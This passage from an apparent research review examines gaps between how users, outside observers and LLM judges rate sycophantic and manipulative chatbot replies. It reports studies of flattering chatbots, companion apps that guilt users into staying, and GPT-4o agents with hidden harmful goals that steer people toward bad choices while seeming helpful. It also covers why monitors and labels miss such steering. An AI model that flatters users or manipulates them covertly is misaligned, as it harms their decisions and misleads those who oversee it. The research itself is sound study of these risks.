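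Naveed and Fain's results don't show that people knowingly prefer inaccurate answers. They measured accuracy with factual questions and approval with policy discussions, so participants may never have seen the strongly sycophantic version give in on a factual question. They also couldn't separate agreement from tone, whereas the Stanford researchers did so by varying the style of the replies.

The effects on opinions were weaker than in the Stanford experiments. Participants changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions and on average ended up more confident, but neither result differed significantly between versions. The objective version seemed more likely than the baseline to leave people less sure, but the overall differences between versions were no longer quite significant after correction for the number of tests. People may have firmer opinions on plastic bans than on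 whether they should have apologized to a sister, or they may care less about what an AI thinks of them.

### The emails turned out equally good

Another 198 people had to write two emails themselves, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them after getting feedback from one version of the AI. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the first and last drafts blind.

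The grader rated the final drafts about equally. After adjusting for first-draft quality, the other three versions' averages were all within 0.05 points of the baseline's on the 5-point scale. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words made no measurable difference to quality.

The grader scored the users' drafts and never the AI's feedback, so it is not the kind of observer needed to measure a rating gap. Its scores show how useful the feedback was for improving the drafts. An observer who rated the feedback might still think the sycophantic version praised a dull email too much, even if the user went on to fix the dull parts.

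The sycophantic feedback did no detectable harm to the emails, so low ratings from observers would have identified only a fault in its manner. But the task was not well suited to revealing harm, because the emails were short and the improvements small. Someone with an unworkable business plan has more to lose from missing criticism than someone writing to a landlord about noise.

### Users who noticed for themselves

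Some recipients recognize sycophancy without help from researchers. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. They found these by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their study can show how some users detect it but not how many do.

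The simplest sign was stock praise, such as calling every question "fantastic." Other users ran tests. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately suggested weak ideas and found that it supported all of them. Others gave the same request to another company's model, rephrased a question and saw ChatGPT reverse its answer, or pretended to be a different person.

Most of these tests involve comparing replies. A user who has seen ChatGPT praise a bad idea has a reason to discount its praise for a good one, but a user who reads only one flattering reply may think it fair. This fits the finding that participants who interacted with only one AI considered it objective. It also suggests that recipients' ratings could move closer to observers' if recipients saw both an agreeable and a plain reply to the same request before rating either.

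Users who notice sycophancy don't always object to it. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies and valued them. A high rating from such a user may mean that the reply suited them, even if observers find it uncritical.

### The missing observers

None of these studies had outsiders rate the same replies that users rated. Other researchers have asked outsiders about sycophantic transcripts, but the Stanford live experiment already has recipients' ratings of 800 conversations about real conflicts, with users randomly assigned to one of two kinds of AI. To turn it into a paired design, researchers would need to show observers the transcripts and ask them the same question about quality, answered from their own perspective rather than the user's.

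Recipients preferred the sycophantic AI by 0.46 points. If observers had no preference, the relative gap would also be 0.46, and the study would be large enough to detect it. With about 400 conversations of each kind and three observers per conversation, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.10 on the assumptions used earlier for random error. The standard error would be about 0.15 if the gap varied between conversations as much as it did in DUO, with DUO's 5-point scale stretched to 7 points. A gap of 0.46 would be at least three times either figure. If observers preferred the sycophantic AI by as much as recipients did, the gap would be zero, and the recipients' higher ratings would be no evidence that being the recipient had swayed them.

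Observers should also say who they think was in the wrong, ideally after reading only the user's first description of the conflict, because users who talked to the sycophantic AI probably sounded surer of themselves by the end of the eight rounds of conversation. Their answers would supply the judgments of conduct that the live experiment lacked. They would also show whether observers mark down agreeable replies only when they blame the user, or even when they think the user was right.

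In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, users rated the baseline and the strongly sycophantic version about the same, although one was nearly seven times as accurate as the other under pressure. If observers rated the strongly sycophantic version lower than the baseline, their ratings would reveal a difference that users' ratings had missed. Researchers would then need to check that the observers were reacting to unwarranted agreement and not just to a gushing style.

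## What outside readers notice and miss in supportive replies

If observers don't notice that a chatbot is agreeing too much, their ratings can't correct the recipient's. In several studies of conversations where people describe stress, grief or a quarrel, observers easily noticed some kinds of sycophancy but often missed others.

### Readers mark down grovelling but not agreement

Rehani and colleagues used the answers of 877 outside readers to build the Social Sycophancy Scale. Of these readers, 586 read a conversation with one of two chatbots, one instructed to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user's view. Each person read one conversation about a personal or moral problem, with the speakers labelled only A and B, and rated statements about B from 1 to 5. The final scale has eight statements.

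Readers could easily tell the chatbots apart. In one sample, the sycophantic chatbot averaged 4.09 on the scale and the challenging one averaged 2.70. In the next, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. These differences are 2.32 and 1.57 standard deviations, which are very large effects in psychology. If the scores follow bell curves, one reader's score would be enough to identify the chatbot roughly 88% of the time in the first of these samples and 78% in the second.

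The eight statements form three groups, or factors. The table shows how strongly each factor correlated with readers' trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it, with one figure for each sample.

| Factor | Example statement | Trust | Wish to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | "Appeared eager to please A" | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
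| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed to grovel and more when it seemed enthusiastic. Agreement was not correlated with trust overall. Readers may still like agreement slightly, because chatbots that agreed also tended to grovel, which could have hidden the benefit. The published correlations imply that among chatbots that seemed to grovel equally, agreement and trust correlate at about 0.2 in both samples. All of these correlations compare answers from the same person, so readers who distrusted a chatbot for some other reason may have been more likely to say it grovelled.

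Recipients seem to care more about agreement than observers do. For example, Naveed and Fain's users rated the objective version lowest for respect. If recipients reward agreement and observers are indifferent to it, agreeable replies should produce a positive relative gap. Rehani and colleagues suspect that the two groups differ, and call for testing the scale with people who rate their own conversations.

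Such a study could compare recipients' and observers' answers to each statement. If observers say that a chatbot showed excessive flattery and the recipient doesn't, the recipient has probably overlooked it. The scale is less useful for deciding whether agreement was warranted, because "Supported A's viewpoint" is equally true of a chatbot that backs a user who is right. The researchers also tried statements about sincerity, which is central to several dictionary definitions of sycophancy, but dropped them because they related inconsistently to the other statements.

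### Endorsements that many readers overlooked

The sycophantic chatbot in those experiments was designed to be extreme. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler form of sycophancy. They had GPT-5.6 reply three times to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

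Chi and colleagues scored the replies on three kinds of behaviour. *Soothe* means comforting the user, such as by acknowledging their feelings or calming them down. *Reframe* means offering another way to see the situation. *Endorse* mostly means agreeing with the user about why something happened or who is to blame, as in "They clearly don't respect you" when the only evidence is the user's own account. It also includes heightening emotion.

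The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the version with no instructions, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. The friend version presented guesses about other people's motives or the future as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version, though both could sound equally kind.

To see whether ordinary readers noticed, the researchers showed 94 American adults one post each with its three replies, 90 replies in all. Readers didn't know that an AI had written the replies. They filled in a simplified version of the researchers' checklist, and about three people rated each reply. Two clinically trained raters separately coded 60 of the replies. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement, but the figure for single lay readers uses a different statistic from the rows below it.

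| Measure | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours both trained raters found that most lay readers caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours both trained raters found absent that most lay readers also marked absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement among single lay readers | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between the lay average and the trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

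Despite the paper's title, these readers were outsiders rather than the users, and nobody asked the people who had written the posts what they thought of the replies. The study therefore can't show a gap between recipients' and observers' ratings. It does show that observers may miss endorsement even when it is an explicit item on their checklist, in which case they have no reason to lower their ratings for it.

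The 60% figure is based on 18 of only 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Those 30 are the instances on which both trained raters agreed, so they were probably the clearest ones. Lay readers may miss more of the subtle cases.

Even a specificity of 86% would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose 30 replies in 100 contain a particular kind of endorsement, which is within the 19% to 40% range that Chi and colleagues found. A majority of lay readers would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70, so more than a third of their flags would be wrong.

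Readers rated the three versions about equally helpful: 2.73 for no instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings can hide differences in endorsement. This is plausible, but comparing whole personas is a weak test of it. If readers took half a point off every reply that presented a guess as fact, a difference of 13 percentage points between personas in how often this happened would lower the friend's average by less than 0.07 points, which the study was too small to detect. Comparing the helpfulness ratings of individual replies with and without endorsement would be more informative.

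Endorsement can also be right. Chi and colleagues note that someone who has been treated unfairly may benefit from being told so. Their checklist records whether a reply took the user's side, but someone still has to judge whether the post justified it.

### Observers also like AI sympathy

Warmth may raise observers' ratings about as much as recipients'. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They were observers because they had no connection to the experiences.

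In the third experiment, the human replies came from five volunteers trained to answer calls to a Toronto crisis line. Readers still rated the AI replies more compassionate, at 4.08 out of 5 on average, against 3.47. They preferred the AI reply 74% of the time when they weren't told who had written each one, and 62% of the time when the replies were labelled. The AI's lead in compassion was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

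A small rating gap for a supportive reply is therefore poor evidence that the reply isn't sycophantic, because the comfort may have pleased everyone who read it. In the rating model, *a* would then be close to 1 for warmth. It may also be close to 1 for agreement. The fourth experiment measured how "validating" a reply was partly by whether it agreed with the person, and readers rated the AI as more validating than the crisis-line volunteers (3.54 compared with 3.24).

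Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for people who receive the sympathy. They describe an earlier experiment in which recipients also found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but this advantage disappeared when recipients believed an AI had written the reply. Recipients and outside readers therefore both seem to like AI sympathy, but these studies compare AI replies with human ones and don't test agreeable AI replies against plain ones.

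Author labels can also change scores enough to distort the gap between recipients' and observers' ratings. In the third experiment, labelling the authors reduced the AI's lead in compassion from 0.83 to 0.38 points, though some of that change may have come from higher ratings of the human replies. If recipients know they are talking to an AI and observers read the same reply unlabelled, the observers may rate it more generously, which would hide part of the gap.

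### Trained readers are stricter

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of observer on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The observers were online workers, language models, and three communication specialists who co-wrote the paper. All of them answered the same 21 questions about the conversations.

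The online workers gave higher average ratings than the specialists on 18 of the 21 questions. They also sometimes saw support where the specialists saw the opposite. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The specialists considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four online workers, one agreed, but the other three thought it validated the person's feelings, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay readers give credit for good intentions.

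Kumar and colleagues also had recipients' ratings for 50 of these conversations. This is close to a direct comparison of recipients' and observers' ratings of the same output, although people rather than AI wrote the replies and the two groups answered slightly different questions. Recipients reported how the reply had made them feel, while observers predicted how it would make the recipient feel. Recipients' ratings agreed more closely with the online workers' (a median of 0.33) than with the specialists' (0.11).

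One reason may be that recipients and online workers both rated generously. Most of the recipients' ratings were between 5 and 7 on a 7-point scale, and the statistic that Kumar and colleagues used counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. Specialist observers would therefore probably have produced a larger rating gap than lay observers on the same replies, even if no one had tried to flatter the recipient.

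Trained readers can also be swayed by a well-written reply. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers written by therapists and by language models. Both the therapists and the users in the study rated the models' answers higher for clarity, respect and supportiveness, but the therapists were reluctant to recommend language models for anything beyond general information. Their ratings of the text evidently differed from their professional opinion of the help, so a study that asks trained observers only how supportive a reply is could miss their main reservations.

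### Language models as observers

Specialists are expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges. Rehani and colleagues had three models use their scale to rate 838 conversations with the sycophantic and challenging chatbots. The models' ratings of the two chatbots differed by 4.47, 4.77 and 5.09 standard deviations, roughly two to three times the difference in the human readers' ratings.

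These figures don't show that the models are two or three times as perceptive as the human readers. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Some human readers are stricter than others, which widens the spread and lowers the effect size. Each model rated every conversation itself, so its scores had no spread from this source.

The models' averages for the sycophantic and challenging chatbots were also further apart, by 2.0 to 2.4 points compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for humans. This was most striking for excitement, where human readers rated the challenging chatbot only about 0.4 points below the sycophantic one in each sample, while the models rated it 1.9 to 2.2 points below. The models may have detected something that people missed, or they may have classified a chatbot as sycophantic and then raised its ratings on every statement. If the second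 explanation is right, the models can identify a sycophantic chatbot but are less useful for determining what it did.

Each model rated each conversation only once, so it is unclear whether it would give the same ratings again. The exact models used are also unclear, because the paper's methods and discussion sections name different versions.

LLM judges did well in more demanding tests. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the specialists about as closely as they agreed with one another (medians of 0.60 and 0.58), while the online workers reached only 0.33. In Chi and colleagues' study, two LLM judges scored 0.63 and 0.65 for agreement with the trained raters' average on Endorse, while lay readers scored 0.41.

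A good average can hide a serious weakness, however. When Kumar and colleagues asked whether a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, Gemini's agreement with the specialists was only 0.17, compared with about 0.49 among the specialists themselves. A judge that recognizes comfort but not dismissal would overrate a chatbot that cheerfully brushes a problem aside.

Agreement between the model judges and trained raters also can't rule out errors that both share. In Chi and colleagues' study, both worked from the same checklist and the same post. If the poster had left out her own part in the quarrel, neither group could have known. Both would also miss any kind of sycophancy that the checklist omits.

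The models may also share errors with each other, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Chi and colleagues' two LLM judges agreed more closely with each other on Endorse (0.75) than with the trained raters. But this could also be due to random variation in the scores of the two trained raters, who agreed at only 0.40. With 60 replies, it is hard to tell which. The researchers had also used one judge's scores to select replies with both high and low endorsement, which tends to make agreement higher than it would be on ordinary replies. They warn that LLM judges may share blind spots with the models whose text they rate.

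Other researchers report similar limits. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counselling, cautions that its LLM judges may miss subtle clinical failures or overestimate a reply's quality. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) uses a judge that mainly checks whether an answer matches an expert's reference answer, and acknowledges that this doesn't capture sycophancy. For example, a reply could include everything in the reference answer and also tell the user that everyone else is to blame.

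### Choosing observers for a rating gap

Most recipients are laypeople, so lay observers make the fairest comparison. If the observers are therapists, the gap between their ratings and the recipients' combines the effect of being the recipient with the effect of not being a therapist. But lay observers may be swayed by the same things as recipients, so it helps to have both lay observers and therapists.

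Suppose that recipients rate an agreeable reply 6 out of 7, lay observers 5.5 and trained observers 4. The gap between recipients and observers is 0.5 points with lay observers and 2 with trained ones. Being the recipient can't explain the 1.5-point difference between the two observer groups, since neither group received the reply. The difference could come from sycophancy that also worked on the lay observers, or from the trained observers' higher standards. If lay observers also rate plain replies 1 point higher than trained observers do, higher standards probably account for 1 of the 1.5 points. The remaining half point, which isn't included in the ordinary gap between recipients and lay observers, is a rough estimate of how much more the agreeable reply appealed to lay observers than to trained ones.

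Identifying what the chatbot did is a separate task, and lay readers are poorly suited to it when the behaviour is subtle. Trained raters can code a sample of replies, and an LLM judge can code the rest if its codes agree with theirs for the specific behaviour being studied. In Chi and colleagues' study, trained raters coded 60 replies and LLM judges coded 8,930.

Researchers can also test every kind of observer without relying on the experts' opinion by writing pairs of replies that differ in a single sentence. For example, the chatbot could say in one reply that the user's sister may have been worried about money, and in the other that she wanted to humiliate the user, although nothing in the user's message shows this. Since the researchers inserted the unsupported claim themselves, they can count how often lay readers, therapists and LLM judges find it, and check whether those who find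 it rate the reply lower.

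## Targets' and outsiders' views of manipulative AI

Inserting an unsupported claim into a reply gives researchers something definite to look for. In experiments on manipulation, they instead instruct an AI agent to steer people towards a particular product or opinion without admitting it, then measure whether people shift towards it. Because the researchers know the agent's goal, they can tell manipulation from ordinary advice without relying on anyone's rating.

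They need this advantage because the rating gap is even less reliable for manipulation than for flattery. Flattery works by pleasing the recipient, so it should raise her rating. Manipulation only has to change what she believes or does, and it may do that through guilt or fear rather than praise. Observers may also miss it, as in the earlier example of a chatbot with an undisclosed sponsor. When people rate how good a reply was, manipulation can therefore produce a positive gap, a negative gap or none.

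| Type of steering | Observers notice it | Observers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, such as a flattering sales pitch | Recipient rates the reply higher than observers do | Everyone rates it high, so the gap is near zero |
| Unpleasant, such as a guilt trip | Everyone rates it low, so the gap is near zero | Recipient rates the reply lower than observers do |

The negative gap could arise when a remark touches a sore point that observers know nothing about.

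### Manipulation that annoys people

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai reply when a user says goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app used one of six tactics to keep the conversation going. These included trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon and hinting at something they would miss.

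GPT-4o played the users in this part of the study, so no real user felt guilty. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the replies themselves, so the 37% is an observer's judgement.

In separate experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the increase. The same tactics made people more likely to perceive manipulation, to intend to leave the app and to criticize it to others. Needy or coercive messages had the worst effects.

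The audit and the experiments measured different things, so they don't provide a matched comparison of recipients' and observers' ratings. If observers dislike these messages as much as recipients do, the rating gap will be near zero even though the messages keep people in the conversation. Recipients' low opinion of the needy and coercive messages is already a warning without the gap. The gap would be more useful for detecting manipulation that recipients don't mind.

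### Harmful choices and favourable opinions

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested agents that most people found helpful. They gave 233 people three decisions each. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had one option that suited the situation and three harmful ones, such as a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist or a way of coping that amounted to self-blame. Participants rated the four options before and after talking to an agent for at least ten turns.

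All the agents used GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. The two manipulative agents scored 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. One of the manipulative agents also had a list of psychological tactics. In the table, the first column of figures shows shares of decisions, and the other two show shares of participants.

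| Decision and agent | Switched to a harmful option | Called the agent helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden goal | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

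The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral financial agent, but the published effect sizes match 28.3%.

In the emotional decisions, recipients' opinions barely reflected the harm. The rate of harmful switches was 29.5 percentage points higher with the agent that had a hidden goal but no list of tactics than with the neutral agent, yet the share of people who called it helpful was only 0.7 points lower. In the financial decisions, opinions did reflect some of the harm. Sabour and colleagues describe the manipulative agents' helpfulness as comparable to the neutral agent's, but the percentages imply that 39 of 40 people called the neutral agent helpful, compared with 30 of 38 for the agent with tactics, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

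Giving the agent a list of tactics didn't make it any better at changing people's decisions, but may have made its manipulation easier to notice. In the financial setting, about 11 of 38 people mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with 5 of 38 for the agent without the list, though this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, people who look for manipulative techniques will detect the agent with the list more easily than the one without it, even though both are equally effective.

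The figures for ulterior motives come from a question about participants' overall impressions, which didn't ask about motives, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't write down. Asking directly would probably have revealed more suspicion, but it would also have suggested the idea to participants.

Sabour and colleagues' methods include no ratings of the transcripts by outsiders, but the study would be unusually easy to turn into a paired design. The researchers wrote the user's question, budget and options, and participants played that user. An observer could therefore know almost everything the participant knew, which would nearly rule out private context as an explanation for a gap between their ratings. However, participants had less at stake than someone spending their own money. They also evaluated their agent only once, after all three conversations, so each observer would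 have to read all three.

### Reading a change of mind from a transcript

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Before and after the discussion, they rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Some GPT-4o agents had a harmful hidden goal, such as promoting spending or dependence on AI. Others had a beneficial hidden goal, such as encouraging users to seek support from other people, and the rest had instructions to stay neutral.

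Harmful agents moved beliefs about 10 points towards their goal on average, compared with 1.4 points for neutral agents. Agents with beneficial goals had almost no effect, perhaps because many people already agreed with them. Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points in every group. If the changes are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who talked to a harmful agent would have moved further towards the agent's goal than one who talked to a neutral agent only about 61% of the time. Researchers can therefore use belief change, like the rating gap, to identify a manipulative system over many conversations, but not to tell whether a particular person was manipulated.

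Participants also rated how manipulative the agent was, on a 7-point scale, before learning about its goal. The paper's first version, from March 2026, doesn't report these ratings. The question defined "manipulative" as having a hidden incentive that the agent was pushing the user towards, so an accurate rating would be high even for agents with beneficial goals.

Four language models then acted as observers. Each read the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o's the highest. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The models also misjudged the average size of the change, which was 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted 2.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted 5.5 and 6.1.

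Even the moderate correlations may overstate how much the models learned from the conversations. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up, and the reverse is true at 5, so a model could get part of the change right by predicting that everyone will move towards the middle. Testing a model given only the first rating would show how much the transcript adds.

Looking for manipulative language worked much worse. GPT-4o applied several existing tests for manipulation and deception to all the conversations, and the results were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. Three tests for manipulation or deception had correlations of −0.02, 0.01 and 0.04 with the size of the change. A general rating of persuasiveness did best, at only 0.14. So an observer could correctly identify a manipulative sentence that had no effect, or see nothing wrong with a conversation that changed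 someone's mind.

### Do onlookers detect deception better?

Research on lying gives some reason to expect observers to notice more than recipients. In *The Inferiority of Conversational Participants as Deception Detectors* (1991), David Buller and colleagues found that participants in a conversation detected deception less well than observers did. Participants may be too busy to be suspicious, as with the customers in the sales experiments. They may also be more trusting, since Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) found that people tend to regard the person they are talking to as honest.

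Even if observers detect deception better than targets do, people are generally poor at it. Across the studies in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, people correctly classified statements as lies or truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. They also judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, and someone reading a chatbot transcript can't hear a voice.

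A manipulative chatbot may not need to lie much. Sabour and colleagues classified the replies of the agent that had a list of tactics. It used fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies about financial decisions and 1.9% of those about emotional ones. Its most common tactic was to make the user feel good, which it did in 29.8% and 45.8% of replies, respectively. It also diverted attention from the better options and offered justifications for the harmful ones. An observer who caught every false statement would still miss most of this manipulation.

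### Seeing influence on other people

Observers may also report manipulation that isn't there. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), the sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued that people expect persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves. A chatbot user might think she made up her own mind, while an observer reading the same conversation might think it would sway someone like her. They would then answer "Was this manipulative?" differently even if the chatbot had only given balanced advice.

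Like better detection, this leads observers to report more manipulation than recipients do. A neutral agent helps separate the two, much as plain replies remove leniency from the relative gap. The table shows invented percentages of people in each group who call an agent manipulative.

| Who answers | Agent with a hidden goal | Neutral agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
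| Observers who detect manipulation better | 45% | 5% | 40 points |
| Observers who only expect others to be swayed | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

Observers who only expect others to be swayed report more manipulation than recipients do, but they are no better at telling the two agents apart.

If observers expect other people to be swayed mainly by forceful arguments, the neutral agent won't remove the whole problem, because its replies contain few such arguments. A third agent could openly recommend one option and explain why. If observers call it manipulative about as often as they do the agent with a hidden goal, they are probably reacting to persuasion in general.

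Researchers can ask recipients how much the conversation influenced them and how much it would have influenced another user. If recipients expect others to be more affected, the study shows a third-person effect, and its size roughly indicates how much of the gap between recipients' and observers' ratings it could explain. A narrower question, such as "Did the assistant push one option?", should make the ratings depend less on assumptions that other people are gullible.

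### Showing the user what the agent is doing

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether people resist manipulation when they can see it during the conversation. They adapted the harmful agent from *The Hidden Puppet Master* and had 488 people ask it for advice. About half of the participants saw a notice after the agent's third reply warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

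Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal without labels and 3.3 points with them. The labels also led participants to rate the agent less favourably on 7-point scales, which they completed before the researchers revealed the hidden goal.

| Measure | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change towards the agent's goal (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
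| The agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |

Smith and colleagues report that labels reduced the change in belief by 78%, but that percentage depends on how they chose the topics. They offered each participant the topics that person had rated lowest for belief and confidence. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing has persuaded them. If 3 points of the rise in each group came from this, the agent's true effect would be 12.3 points without labels and 0.3 with them, a reduction of 98%. The 12-point difference between the groups would stay the same.

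The labels may have changed what participants reported as well as what they believed. After reading that the agent was manipulating them, participants may have wanted to show the researchers that it hadn't succeeded. They may also have become suspicious of everything the agent said. No group saw labels on a neutral agent's replies, so the study can't show whether the labels helped people separate good advice from bad.

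These labels came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic and a goal before composing each reply, so an ordinary observer couldn't have written them. The researchers first tried to infer the tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when labelling 100 replies (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and an LLM classifier hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore tests the effect of labels taken from the agent's plan, and labels based on an observer's reading might protect people much less.

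Still, some people sensed the manipulation without labels. In early interviews, participants often recognized the agent's intentions, so the researchers made the agent subtler for the main experiment. One participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". In the main experiment, people without labels rated the advice's bias slightly above the middle of the scale, but they also tended to believe the agent meant well.

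Both groups rated the advice lower after learning the hidden goal. On three of five questions, ratings fell more among people who hadn't seen labels, as one would expect if they were learning something new. This resembles the debriefing test suggested earlier for flattery.

### Measures to collect alongside ratings

Measuring belief change is the most direct way to supplement ratings, provided that people answer the same question before and after the conversation and that a comparable group talks to a neutral agent. Without that group, researchers would blame the manipulative agent for changes that also happen with a neutral one. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, for example, some users of the neutral agent also switched to harmful options.

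People's confidence would be a poor measure of whether an AI agent had influenced them. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose by about 11 points out of 100 both among people who followed the agent and among those who resisted it.

Measuring choices matters because people don't always act on their opinion of an agent. The labels lowered opinions of the agent's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations but lowered intentions to act on its advice by only 0.52. Those intentions are also only predictions of what participants would do. Giving participants a small budget and letting them keep what they buy would show whether they follow the advice when it costs them money.

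Belief change and choices can't identify manipulation on their own, since honest arguments affect them too, but they can when the agent's hidden goal is known. If people who talk to an agent move 10 points further towards its hidden goal than people who talk to a neutral agent, it has manipulated them, even if recipients and observers both rate it highly. If observers rate the agent 3 and beliefs don't move, researchers can use the goal to tell whether observers noticed a failed attempt or simply disliked the agent's style. Failed attempts count too, because harm in the process is distinct from harm in the outcome.

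*The Hidden Puppet Master* has conversations with belief ratings, known goals and recipients' ratings of manipulativeness. Observers could read the transcripts and answer the same manipulativeness question, so each conversation would have ratings from both recipients and observers. About 340 people talked to a harmful agent and a similar number to a neutral one. With three observers per conversation and the earlier assumptions about random error, the relative gap would have a standard error of about 0.11 points on the 7-point scale. Researchers could then check whether observers' ratings separate the harmful agents from the neutral ones better than recipients' ratings do.

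## Replies fitted to a known user: personalization and private context

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the researchers wrote the participant's situation, so an observer could have known nearly everything the participant knew. Someone who reads an ordinary user's chat knows less about the user's situation and will sometimes rate a good reply too low, as three invented examples show.

A database administrator asks why a query has slowed down, and the chatbot answers with one line naming the missing index. She fixes the problem in a minute and rates the reply 7. An observer who has never worked with databases finds it curt and rates it 4.

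A doctoral student asks whether his chapter is worth revising. The chatbot tells him, correctly, that the main argument is sound and the work is worth finishing. An observer takes off points for the missing criticism, not knowing that the student's supervisor went through every fault with him the day before and that the student needed a reason to continue.

A man asks how to get to a wedding, and the chatbot suggests a five-hour train journey without mentioning that the drive takes three. Weeks earlier, he had told it that he could no longer drive because he'd had a seizure. The observer, who reads only today's chat, thinks the chatbot missed the obvious answer.

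One extra fact would correct the observer's rating of the reply about the train journey. Rating the database answer requires an observer who knows databases, and rating the encouragement requires one who knows what the student wanted.

In all these cases, the recipient has more evidence than the observer and also has to use the answer. The observer is the better judge only if the recipient's stake in the answer distorts his rating more than missing context distorts the observer's. As chatbots remember more about their users, observers will lack more of the context behind each reply.

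### Replies generated from real conversation histories

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students ask the study's chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks, an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then had five models answer new questions with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history.

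Ten of the new questions described conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
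|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

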